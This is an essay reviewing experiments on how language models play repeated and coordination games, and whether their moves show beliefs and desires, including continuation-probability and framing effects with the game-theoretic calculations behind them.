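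Alternatively, GPT-4 may have registered the pattern but not used it to choose its moves. The record it used to predict the alternation was also in the prompt when it chose. A representationalist can accept that a belief sometimes fails to affect an action, as when a distracted driver takes her usual road although she knows it is closed. But GPT-4's failure was systematic, which gives reason to doubt, as Goldstein and Levinstein do, that such a representation should be called a belief.

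The remaining possibility is that GPT-4 wanted something other than points. A player who wants to finish ahead of her partner should always choose football, because she scores 3 points more than her partner when they meet there, 3 fewer when they meet at the ballet, and the same when they miss each other. Against the alternator, GPT-4 won by 50 to 35, while perfect alternation would have produced a draw. A player who wanted points might also choose football in earlier rounds, hoping that her partner would stop alternating, but that hope cannot explain why GPT-4 chose football in round 10, the last round, when its partner went to the ballet.

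The desire to finish ahead fits the other results badly. A player with that desire would not have given in to the program that always went to the ballet, since she would lose by 3 points every time they both went there. She also would not have started to alternate after predicting correctly, because she could have used the prediction to decide when to avoid the ballet. Someone who thinks GPT-4 wanted to finish ahead would have to say that being asked for a prediction changed what it wanted. An absent or crude belief explains all of these results more simply.

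Three further tests would help to tell the explanations apart:

- The experimenter could tell GPT-4 before each round where its partner will go. If it had only lacked the belief, it should now follow its partner. If it wanted to finish ahead, it should stay with football.
- She could use a partner who goes to the ballet three times, then to football once, and repeats this. A player who counts moves would choose the ballet from round 2 onwards, and one who understands the order would also switch to football every fourth round.
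- To detect a belief that GPT-4 had but did not use, she would have to look for the partner's next move in the network's activations while it chose. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's internal settings, so outsiders can't do this, but researchers have tried it with other models in games with hidden cards.

Good play does not prove that a model could have predicted its opponent, either. *Position* (2024) argues that the usual tests of whether language models understand other minds are broken. It describes a trained model that adapted to its partners better than it predicted them, and concludes that neither ability implies the other. A representationalist could say that such a model has beliefs about its partner which it can't report, and a sceptic could say that it has learned which moves score well.

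### Inferring expectations from choices alone

Asking a model for a prediction can change how it plays. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to infer models' expectations from their moves instead. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash between August and October 2025 and compared them with people.

In one of their games, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best to work when the employer inspects and to shirk when he doesn't. Each model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to its habits. The researchers then compared three accounts of how the employee might choose:

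- In reinforcement learning, she repeats whatever has paid well and has no view of the employer at all.
- In fictitious play, she estimates how likely he is to inspect and chooses the best response. If her estimate is 50 percent and her learning rate is 0.3, an inspection raises it three tenths of the way to 100 percent, or to 65 percent, and a round without one lowers it to 35 percent.
- In influence play, she also considers that he is learning about her. If she has just shirked, he will expect more shirking, so she raises her estimate that he will inspect.

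Sohail and colleagues turned each account into equations and checked which one best predicted the choices. Influence play best predicted both people's choices and GPT-5's, and GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Reinforcement learning best predicted the choices of DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 when the researchers only asked for a move. When the researchers had them predict the employer's move first, DeepSeek's choices fitted fictitious play and GPT-4.1's fitted influence play.

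The best-fitting account may still fit poorly. The researchers checked this by simulating players that followed each winning account. For DeepSeek without predictions, reinforcement learning produced an employee who worked in 66 percent of rounds, while the real DeepSeek worked in about 1 percent. DeepSeek had hardly learned from the results. Influence play reproduced GPT-5's earnings and how often it worked, but GPT-5 changed its move in 53 percent of rounds and the simulated player in only 43 percent. Like a search for the goal that best explains a program's behaviour, this method can only find the best account on the researcher's list.

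Gemini's results show that predicting first can help a model for reasons other than accurate beliefs. Gemini earned 22.4 cents per round when it predicted the employer's move and 14.2 when it didn't, even though its predictions were worse than chance. Predicting probably helped by making it vary its moves, because the program playing the employer exploits an employee who always does the same thing. Across the groups of models and people, those that changed their moves more often earned more. Varying moves doesn't explain GPT-4's results in the Battle of the Sexes, however. If GPT-4 had switched at random, it would have met the alternator in about half the rounds, but it met him in eight out of ten because it switched at the right moments.

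The researchers also had GPT-5, DeepSeek and people play rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. For the models, the letters J, Q and Z replaced the usual names of the moves. People and DeepSeek did worse against more sophisticated programs, while GPT-5 did better. The researchers estimated from GPT-5's moves which level it took its opponent to be, and by the end of a match these estimates were more accurate than those for people. GPT-5 had an advantage, though, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them.

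The estimates also depend on the equations used to obtain them. A different account, in which the player has no changing estimate of the opponent's level, described GPT-5's moves more simply. Players whose inferred beliefs more often led them to the right level of reasoning did not score significantly higher. An interpretationist could still credit GPT-5 with beliefs about its opponent, because assuming it has them predicts its moves well. A representationalist would want to know whether anything in the network corresponds to the estimate, and Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that choices cannot settle this.

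### Does a message reveal a plan or create one?

When a model writes down a prediction before it moves, the prediction becomes part of the text from which it chooses. A message to the other player has a similar effect. Game theorists call messages cheap talk if sending them doesn't change the payoffs or commit anyone to a move. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that the effect of such messages on play in the Battle of the Sexes varied with the model and the language. Llama 4 often did slightly better without them in English and Arabic.

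Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied cheap talk in four other games: the prisoner's dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Harmony. The games use the same four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, but assign them to different outcomes. In Harmony, for example, option A is better than option B whatever the other player does. The researchers presented each game in six ways, such as a business deal or international relations. The players were four small open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download: Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3. In half the matches, each player sent one sentence to the other before every round.

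Players changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only by 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. In a few of the social and team versions, Gemma or Falcon switched more often with messages than without.

Players who choose at random with fixed odds switch at most half the time on average. Qwen switched 94 percent of the time without messages, and most of its players changed their move after every round. They were not taking turns with their partners. In Harmony, two Qwen players usually chose A together, then B together, which earned them an average of 2.5 points per round when they could have had 5. Lorè and colleagues suggest the model may have tended to avoid its own last answer.

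This habit shows why alternation is weak evidence of a belief about a partner. If Qwen also switched its choice every round in the Battle of the Sexes and happened to start with football, it would match the alternating partner in all ten rounds. An experimenter could test for the habit by having the partner stop alternating halfway through.

Qwen and Granite played less steadily without messages, so the exchange of messages seems to have created their steadiness rather than only revealing plans they already had. The messages might have given each player a plan of its own or an idea of what to expect from its partner, or the extra text between moves might have been enough by itself.

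To separate these effects, the researchers went back to rounds from matches with messages. They kept the record of play fixed, changed only the latest message and measured the probability that the model would choose A. If this probability is *p* in one round and *q* in the next, the chance that the two moves differ is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right measures how far the model's inclination moves between rounds. The other two measure how undecided it is in each round. A model with *p* = *q* = 0.5 has a 50 percent chance of switching because it is undecided. A model with *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.05 has a 90 percent chance, nearly all of it because its inclination has reversed.

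| Text shown to Qwen before its move | Fall in expected switching, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 |
| Qwen's own message, presented as the partner's | 13.1 |
| Qwen's own message, presented as its own | 4.7 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 |
| Unrelated text, presented as the partner's message | −8.2 |

When the prompt presented Qwen's message as its own, the message steadied Qwen's play only a little, less than unrelated text did. The same words steadied it far more when they seemed to come from Qwen's partner. This fits better with the idea that Qwen responds to what its partner seems to intend than with the idea that it announces a plan and then sticks to it. Responding in this way is closer to having a belief about the partner than to having a plan of its own.

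The latest message explains only part of the effect. Messages greatly reduced Granite's switching over whole matches, but deleting just the latest one made almost no difference. Once early messages have led to a few steady rounds, the record of those rounds may be enough to keep play steady.

The models also combined a partner's messages with the record of its moves. Lorè and colleagues gave them either a message about mutual benefit or one in which the partner put itself first. The selfish message made Gemma play less steadily than the friendly message did if the partner had just chosen A, and more steadily if the partner had just chosen B. In the prisoner's dilemma, where A means cooperating, we would expect this from a player who compares her partner's words with his conduct. But the result is an average over all four games, and in Harmony even a selfish partner should choose A.

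During the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also found a direction in Qwen's and Falcon's activations that distinguished the friendly message from the selfish one, and removed it whenever the model chose a move. When they did this in one of Qwen's later layers, its rate of switching moves between rounds rose from 6 to 70 percent, though it remained confident in each round. Something in that part of the network therefore helped to keep its moves steady, which a representationalist could not have learned from the moves alone. This doesn't show that the component was a plan or a belief, because the friendly and selfish messages also favoured different moves. The researchers also did not check whether removing a random direction of the same size would have disrupted play just as much.

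A plan that begins with a message may still be a real plan, since people sometimes make up their minds while saying what they will do. To find out whether a model had made up its mind beforehand, an experimenter could have it write a message in every round, then delete the message before the model moves and before its partner sees it. If the model's moves still matched the deleted messages, that would show it already had a plan when it wrote them. If it went back to flipping, that would show it had needed the messages to follow a plan.

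## The prisoner's dilemma with a varying chance of another round

A plan for later rounds is worth following only if later rounds are likely. Experimenters can use this to test why a model cooperates. They tell it the chance that the match will end after each round, then vary that chance while keeping each round's moves and payoffs the same. A player who wants points, and cooperates because she expects her partner to return the favour, should stop cooperating when the match will probably end before he can.

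The ending has to be uncertain, because players who know which round is last have a reason to defect in every round. In a match of exactly ten rounds, defecting in round 10 gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If both players see this, nothing they do in round 9 can affect round 10, so they should defect in round 9 too, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It is a poor standard for judging players who don't know when the match will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had scored cooperation against that standard although nobody had told the models how many rounds to expect.

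### How likely must another round be?

Call the payoff for defecting against a cooperator *T*, the payoff for mutual cooperation *R* and the payoff for mutual defection *P*. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the present one. Suppose a player faces an opponent who plays grim trigger and so never forgives a defection. If she always cooperates, she can expect

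*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + ... = *R*/(1 − δ)

If she defects now, she gets *T* once, and after that both of them defect:

*T* + δ*P* + δ²*P* + ... = *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the chance of another round, δ, is at least that high, two players who both use grim trigger cooperate throughout, and neither could do better by switching strategy. Tit for tat deters defection less because it is more forgiving. A player facing it could alternate between defecting and cooperating, and steady cooperation does at least as well as this only if δ is at least two thirds.

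A real player may not know whether her opponent returns cooperation. Suppose she thinks he either plays grim trigger or always defects. If he always defects, she scores one point less by cooperating in the first round. The table shows how confident she must be that he plays grim trigger for the risk to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Expected points from cooperating with grim trigger | Expected points from defecting against grim trigger | Confidence needed to cooperate |
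|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 6% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.33 | Never enough |

If the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, a player who wants points should cooperate even if she is fairly pessimistic about her opponent. At 25 percent, she needs more confidence in him to cooperate, and at 75 percent she should defect whichever type of opponent he is.

### Tournaments with three chances of ending

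In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used these payoffs and these three chances of ending. They gave each model the payoffs, the chance of ending and the record of the match, told it to maximise its total score, and asked it for a written reason followed by a move. No match lasted more than 30 rounds.

Most of their seven tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies. Besides tit for tat and grim trigger, the classic strategies included:

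- a generous tit for tat, which forgives one defection in ten, and a suspicious one, which opens by defecting
- win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches
- Gradual, which punishes each new defection for longer than the last, and Prober, which defects in round 2 to see how the opponent reacts
- players that alternate or choose at random
- Bayesian, which keeps a probability for each of four types of opponent, updates the probabilities after every move and plays the best response to the likeliest type.

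Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player played every other player, and those who scored best had more copies in the next phase. The table shows how often each model cooperated over a whole tournament.

| | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |
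| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did roughly what a player who wants points should do. It mostly cooperated when another round was likely, and almost always defected when the match would probably end. By the last phase, the number of Gemini players had grown from 2 to 16. An interpretationist could predict its moves well by saying that it wanted points and believed it had little to lose from retaliation when the match was likely to end. Its cooperation also fell, though by less, when the chance of the match ending rose from 10 to 25 percent. This fits a player who is unsure about her opponents, since she needs more confidence in them to cooperate at 25 percent.

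GPT-4o mini cooperated in all three conditions. This was sensible when each round had a 10 or 25 percent chance of being the last, but at 75 percent cooperating lost it points, and it died out by the third phase of that tournament. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 96 percent of the time in a separate tournament among three language models, a Bayesian player and a random player. That tournament used only a 10 percent chance, so it doesn't show whether Claude would have adapted to a higher one.

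### How the models responded to defection

GPT-4o mini cooperated more often when matches were shorter, but this doesn't necessarily mean it became kinder. When a match has a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, most matches last only one round, so the cooperation rate mainly reflects opening moves. Longer matches give a player more chances to retaliate. We can remove this effect by looking at how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round.

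| Model and chance of ending | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5% | 19% | 56% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 100% | 17% | No cases | No cases |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
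| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini's play at 75 percent as unconditional cooperation, but it retaliated five of the six times it could. It usually opened by cooperating, continued while its partner did, and mostly defected after a defection. This strategy hardly changed with the chance of another round.

When the chance of a match ending after each round was 10 or 25 percent, Gemini's responses were close to grim trigger. Gemini became slightly less forgiving as the matches got shorter, while GPT-4o mini became slightly more forgiving. These differences may mean little, because the researchers ran each tournament once and the mix of opponents affects the figures. In another tournament with a 10 percent chance of ending, they kept adding a random player, and Gemini forgave 11 percent of defections instead of 3 percent. The researchers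 attribute this to the models adapting to a noisier environment. But the models saw only the record of their current match, so they couldn't know who else was in the tournament. Different opponents had produced different records, and a model could forgive more in response to those records without changing its strategy.

Claude 3 Haiku forgave far more than either of the others, returning to cooperation after 63 percent of defections by its opponent alone.

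### Newer models and longer games

By October 2026, the models in these tournaments were old. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, the open-weight model Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o. They told each model to maximise its own points and replaced the names of the moves with neutral labels. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2 points and mutual defection 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator 0, so the threshold was again 0.5.

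When there was only one round, the newer models nearly always defected. When there was an 80 percent chance of another round, the average payoff rose from 1.10 to 1.77, close to the 2 points that full cooperation earns. We would expect this shift from players who want points and think their partners will reciprocate. Changing the chance to 70 or 90 percent made no difference, but all three values are above the threshold for sustaining cooperation, so a player who wants points had no reason to change.

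The models may nevertheless have been following the simple textbook rule of defecting in single games and cooperating in repeated ones. Tewolde and colleagues also had players change partners every round and see the new partner's record. In this version, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though a lower chance of another round gives players less reason to cooperate. An experimenter would have to test values between 0 and 70 percent to find out whether the models can weigh the chance of another round.

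In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model for its move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, rather than waiting for these situations to arise in matches. They asked 50 times in each case. This gave them the model's whole strategy, provided that its move depends only on the previous round. They called the moves L and R, used the same payoffs as Payne and Alloui-Cros, and set the chance of the match ending after each round at 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent.

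As the chance of the match ending rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 each kept the same strategy at all four chances of ending. Llama played grim trigger, which is a best response to itself even at 50 percent, where cooperating and defecting are worth the same. Claude defected once after being exploited and then went back to cooperating. A player who always defects against Claude's strategy earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. In an endless match this averages 3 points a round, the same as cooperating, but in a match that may stop, getting the 5 first is an advantage. With a 50 percent chance of ending, always defecting against Claude is worth 7.33 points and always cooperating is worth 6.

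A model can therefore not react to the chance of another round without making a mistake. Llama's strategy suited all four values, and we cannot tell from these results whether Llama would have abandoned it at 75 percent. Pal and colleagues never went above 50 percent, so they did not test the case in which a player who wants points should certainly defect.

The five models also played each other for exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every match and never earlier. The other four cooperated to the end even though they knew which round was last. A player who wants only points for herself should defect in that round whatever she expects her partner to do, so a mistaken belief about the partner cannot explain why the four models cooperated. They may have wanted something other than points for themselves, or they may not have worked out that defecting in the last round would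 earn them more.

Pal and colleagues also added "Maximize your own number of points" to their original prompt, which gave the models a goal but didn't tell them how to reach it. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting nearly always, although the match was to last several rounds. Llama played grim trigger, and GPT-5 kept cooperating in some situations. The first three seem to have connected a selfish instruction with a selfish move. The newer models in the study by Tewolde and colleagues received a similar instruction but mostly cooperated. Writing out their reasoning first may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning also mostly cooperated.

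### Do written reasons explain the moves?

The reasons that models write before moving look like direct evidence of their beliefs. In the tournament where each round had a 75 percent chance of being the last, Gemini usually mentioned how long the game was likely to continue and then defected. If the reasons it wrote produced its moves, we could use them as well as the moves to infer what Gemini expected.

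Payne and Alloui-Cros had a Gemini model and Claude 3 Haiku code a random tenth of the 31,949 reasons. The models noted whether each reason referred, explicitly or by implication, to the chance of the game ending or the number of rounds left, and whether it contained a hypothesis about the opponent. They agreed 84 percent of the time on the first question and 87 percent on the second. Gemini counted only claims about what type of player the opponent was as hypotheses, while Claude also counted any reason that depended on the opponent's earlier moves.

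Where both coders agreed, 95 percent of Gemini's reasons mentioned the horizon, compared with 76 percent of those from OpenAI's models. The researchers' separate counts for individual tournaments add up to lower figures, 70 and 58 percent, but Gemini's is still higher. Both families mentioned the opponent in about three quarters of their reasons. When the game had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, 146 of 148 sampled reasons from Gemini mentioned the horizon, compared with three of ten from GPT-4o mini.

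The models' reasons therefore fit their moves, but a press officer can also give a fitting reason for a decision she had no part in. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasons are part of the decision because the model writes them first and they constrain what comes next. They also cite correlations, such as that when an opponent had defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 percent of the time if their reason discussed the opponent, and never if it didn't. But a model that is already likely to retaliate when it starts writing may also be more likely to discuss the opponent, which would produce the correlation even if the reason had no influence on the move.

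Mistakes are more informative. In the only sampled case where Gemini mentioned how long the match might last, given a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, and still cooperated, it had calculated an average of four rounds instead of the correct 1.33. Four rounds would have been right for a 25 percent chance of ending, and cooperating would then have made sense, so the move fitted the mistaken calculation better than the real situation. In another match, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had just defected, and it cooperated again.

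Neither case is decisive. A model inclined to cooperate might produce a false calculation that supports cooperation. GPT-4o mini also forgave nearly a fifth of defections at the horizon of the second example, so an OpenAI model might have cooperated there without misremembering anything. An experimenter could test directly whether a model's reasons influence its move by changing them before it moves. If she replaced "1.33 rounds" with "four rounds" in Gemini's text and Gemini then cooperated, the calculation would have affected its choice. She should also change an unimportant phrase, to check that the model doesn't change its move after just any edit.

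A model may not need to write out its reasons to play well. Tewolde and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with and without written reasoning, and its average payoff in the repeated dilemma was 1.77 points either way. When the model wrote reasons, they could still have guided its moves, but something else must have guided the moves it made without them.

### When the model writes the whole strategy

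Researchers can also learn what a model would do by having it write its strategy as a program. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked language models for complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of single moves. The models described aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in words, which were then turned into Python programs. The researchers could run the programs to check that they behaved as requested. When the researchers had the models criticise and refine their strategies, the aggressive ones performed better and the others changed little.

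*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applied the method to newer models and found that a bias towards cooperation persisted when successful strategies replaced unsuccessful ones in groups of twelve. This finding may not hold for larger groups, since the paper cites a study of groups of hundreds in which newer models led to worse results for everyone.

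In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied games in which each player submits a program that the other can read. They gave models different objectives, including cooperative and deceptive ones, and simulated which kinds of player would spread. They suggest that cooperative players did well in the repeated dilemma partly because strategies like tit for tat are simple to write as programs.

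If the player is a program, an observer can find out what it would do in situations that never came up in play. A computer can run the program at all 1,023 decision points of the ten-round game in an instant. The observer can also read the program to see how it chooses. A tit-for-tat program looks up the opponent's last move, whereas Bayesian calculates how likely the opponent is to be of each type. The two could make the same moves for a whole match, but only Bayesian has internal numbers that represent what kind of player it faces. A representationalist could compare those numbers to beliefs about the opponent, though the numbers represent very little else.

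The disposition that the moves show belongs primarily to the program. Once written, the program runs without the model, and it won't change if the experimenter alters the payoffs unless its instructions allow for that. It resembles Kenton and colleagues' thermostat in this respect. The model has a different disposition, which is to write certain programs when asked.

The program can still be evidence about the model. Someone who leaves instructions for a deputy shows what she wants and expects, provided she understands what the instructions will do. To check whether a model understands its program, an experimenter could insert an error that makes the program defect after mutual cooperation, show the model some results and ask whether the strategy works as intended. The experimenter could also ask for one program for a match with a 10 percent chance of ending after each round and another for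 a match with a 75 percent chance, then have the model play from the same positions. If the programs differed in the right way and the model's moves agreed with them, the programs would be good evidence of how the model is disposed to play. If the model's moves disagreed with the programs, the programs might reflect only what the model had learned about writing game strategies, including which ones are easy to code.

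### Why would a model cooperate whatever the horizon?

GPT-4o mini's cooperation at 75 percent has at least three possible explanations. It may have cared about its partner's points or about cooperation itself. It may have wanted points but ignored the chance that the game would end. Or it may have repeated the familiar advice that cooperation pays in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Its written reasons give some support to the last two. In one written reason, it mentioned the 75 percent chance of ending but chose to cooperate because doing so "could foster trust" if the game continued. It had read the number but gave it little weight, and the appeal to trust sounds like common advice about repeated games. But the reasons are weak evidence if they don't produce the moves.

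Payne and Alloui-Cros doubt that memorisation explains the models' play, because the random endings and unfamiliar opponents were new and because models that had presumably been trained on the same literature played differently. This is evidence that the models weren't merely reciting stored matches. Singh (2025) reports further evidence in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, where the models responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy. But the models could still be applying different pieces of familiar advice, such as the textbook advice to cooperate in long games and defect in short ones. The random ending is also a standard textbook device.

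A high cooperation rate cannot settle the question either. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma when it answered without written reasoning, no matter how much of the earlier play it could see. But Pal and colleagues found that the same model defects after a defection, so it does not cooperate unconditionally.

An experimenter could separate the three explanations by testing two changes, one at a time, in games with a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. In both versions, she would tell the model that its opponent is a program playing grim trigger. In the first, she would add that nobody receives the program's points. In the second, a person would receive them, and she would tell the model that cooperating will earn it 4 points on average and defecting 5.33.

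| Why the model cooperates | Nobody receives the opponent's points | The value of each move is spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| It cares about its partner's points | Defects | Cooperates |
| It ignores the horizon | Cooperates | Defects |
| It repeats familiar advice | Cooperates | Cooperates |

A model that valued cooperation for its own sake would also cooperate in both versions. To distinguish such a model from one that repeats advice, she could keep the names "cooperate" and "defect" but give two defectors 3 points each and two cooperators 1 point each. A model that wanted both players to benefit would now defect, while one that merely associated the word "cooperate" with good play would still cooperate.

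Gemini's defection at 75 percent needs a similar check, since it may have applied a rule that short games call for defection. The experimenter could raise the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4.5 and leave the chance of ending at 75 percent. The threshold would fall to (5 − 4.5)/(5 − 1) = 0.125, below the actual continuation probability of 0.25. Cooperating with a grim-trigger player would then be worth 6 points, and defecting would still be worth 5.33. A player who wants points and knows she faces such an opponent should switch to cooperation, but a model that follows the rule would keep defecting.

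## The same payoffs described in different words

An experimenter can vary the chance of another round to test whether a player's moves change as they should. She also has to test whether the moves stay the same when she describes the game in different words but keeps its payoffs. Language models often fail this second test, and sceptics treat that failure as one of their main objections to crediting the models with beliefs and desires.

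Suppose a model defects when the prompt describes the prisoner's dilemma as a business deal and cooperates when it describes an arrangement between friends. Neither a desire for its own points nor a desire for both players to do well explains both choices. We could say that the model has one desire for business and another for friendship, but if every new wording needs a new desire, we can't predict what the model will do under the next wording.

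Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a language model's output is stable enough that goals best explain it. They point out that, on an interpretationist view, a model could represent the world accurately and still behave too haphazardly to have beliefs and desires.

Training gives some reason to expect a model's choices to change with the wording of a game. Developers use ratings that reward each answer for suiting its own prompt. Nobody has to compare the model's answers to two descriptions of the same game, so each answer may look sensible even if the two serve no common goal. The model would then have dispositions to act, but shallow ones that depend on how the prompt is worded.

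### Executives and friends

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind of stability. It calls a change of description payoff-equivalent if the players still have the same actions and payoffs, apart from new names. A model has strategic robustness if it chooses each action as often under one such description as under any other.

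For two descriptions, *b* and *s*, the score is

R = 1 − D(π_b, π_s) / log 2

Here π_b and π_s are the shares of cooperation and defection under each description, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart they are. To calculate it, we take the average *m* of the two distributions and work out how badly *m* predicts each of them:

D(π_b, π_s) = ½ Σ π_b log(π_b/*m*) + ½ Σ π_s log(π_s/*m*)

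The sums run over the two actions. If the distributions are identical, D is 0 and the score is 1. If the model always defects under one description and always cooperates under the other, D is log 2 and the score is 0. With more than two descriptions, the score uses the pair with the largest D.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues took all their data from an experiment that Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, two of the researchers behind the study of cheap talk, published in 2024. Lorè and Heydari had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play four games in five settings, 300 times in each combination. *Same Game, Different Story* uses only two of the settings, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends aiming for a compromise.

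The table shows how often each model cooperated, first with the executives and then with the friends.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9%, 32% | 0%, 99% | 3%, 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13%, 34% | 0%, 99% | 14%, 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17%, 34% | 82%, 100% | 57%, 100% |
| Harmony | 19%, 43% | 100%, 100% | 86%, 100% |

These percentages are approximate, because Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read them off published charts. They then shrank every effect by 30 percent as a stress test, not as an estimate of their reading error. Their main results, a robustness of 0.783 and a 30.7 percentage point rise in cooperation with friends, include this reduction. Without it, robustness would be about 0.69 and the rise about 44 points. The narrow margins of error they report, such as 0.774 to 0.790 for robustness, cover only chance variation in the reconstructed counts.

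A model can also score high despite a substantial change in its play. GPT-3.5's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 9 to 32 percent, but it scored 0.93 because the formula penalises small and medium shifts lightly. GPT-4, which shifted from 0 to 99 percent, scored 0.05.

GPT-3.5 was the most robust of the three models, but it played worst. Even in Harmony, where cooperating is always the better move, it cooperated with the executives only 19 percent of the time. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can get a high robustness score by ignoring the game entirely. Counterfactual stability therefore requires both robustness and responsiveness to the payoffs, and an experimenter has to check the two separately.

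### Did GPT-4 expect more from a friend?

Changing a game's story can give a player a good reason to act differently, even if the payoffs stay the same. Most people would expect a friend who wants a compromise to cooperate more often than a rival executive. If GPT-4 expected this too, its change of behaviour might be evidence for beliefs rather than against them.

We can check this explanation because expecting more cooperation has different effects in different games. In Snowdrift, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In the Stag Hunt, she does best by matching the other player's move.

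For example, Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt can both have the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In Snowdrift, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 1. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, for cooperating and 5*p* for defecting, so cooperating is better only if *p* is less than one third. In the Stag Hunt, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The expected payoff is then 5*p* for cooperating and 1 + 2*p* for defecting, so cooperating is better only if *p* is more than one third.

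A player who wants points for herself, and who expects cooperation from 20 percent of executives and 80 percent of friends, should play like this:

| | With an executive | With a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects | Defects |
| Snowdrift | Cooperates | Defects |
| Stag Hunt | Defects | Cooperates |
| Harmony | Cooperates | Cooperates |

GPT-4 played differently, and only its change in the Stag Hunt is what we would predict if it wanted points and trusted friends more. In the prisoner's dilemma, it went from defecting to cooperating, but a player who wants points should defect whatever it expects the other player to do. It made the same switch in Snowdrift, where expecting more cooperation is a reason to defect.

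The story must therefore have changed something other than GPT-4's expectations. With the executives, its moves fit a player who wants points for herself and thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is more than one third. With friends, they fit a player who wants the largest combined total, since cooperating never lowers that total in any of the four games. GPT-4's moves followed a clear pattern in each setting, but no single desire for points fits both patterns.

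This is less surprising given that the second story describes friends aiming for a compromise, which supplies a goal as well as a relationship. Two descriptions are payoff-equivalent if they give the same points for the same actions, even if they imply different things about which outcomes matter.

People respond to such stories too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross gave people the same prisoner's dilemma under two names, one suggesting a community and the other a market. The name affected how often people cooperated. It gave them a hint about what the others would do and how they were supposed to treat one another, so nobody concludes from the result that they had no beliefs or desires. A language model's reaction to the same hint is likewise no reason to think it has beliefs any less than a person does.

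### A paragraph, a list and a table

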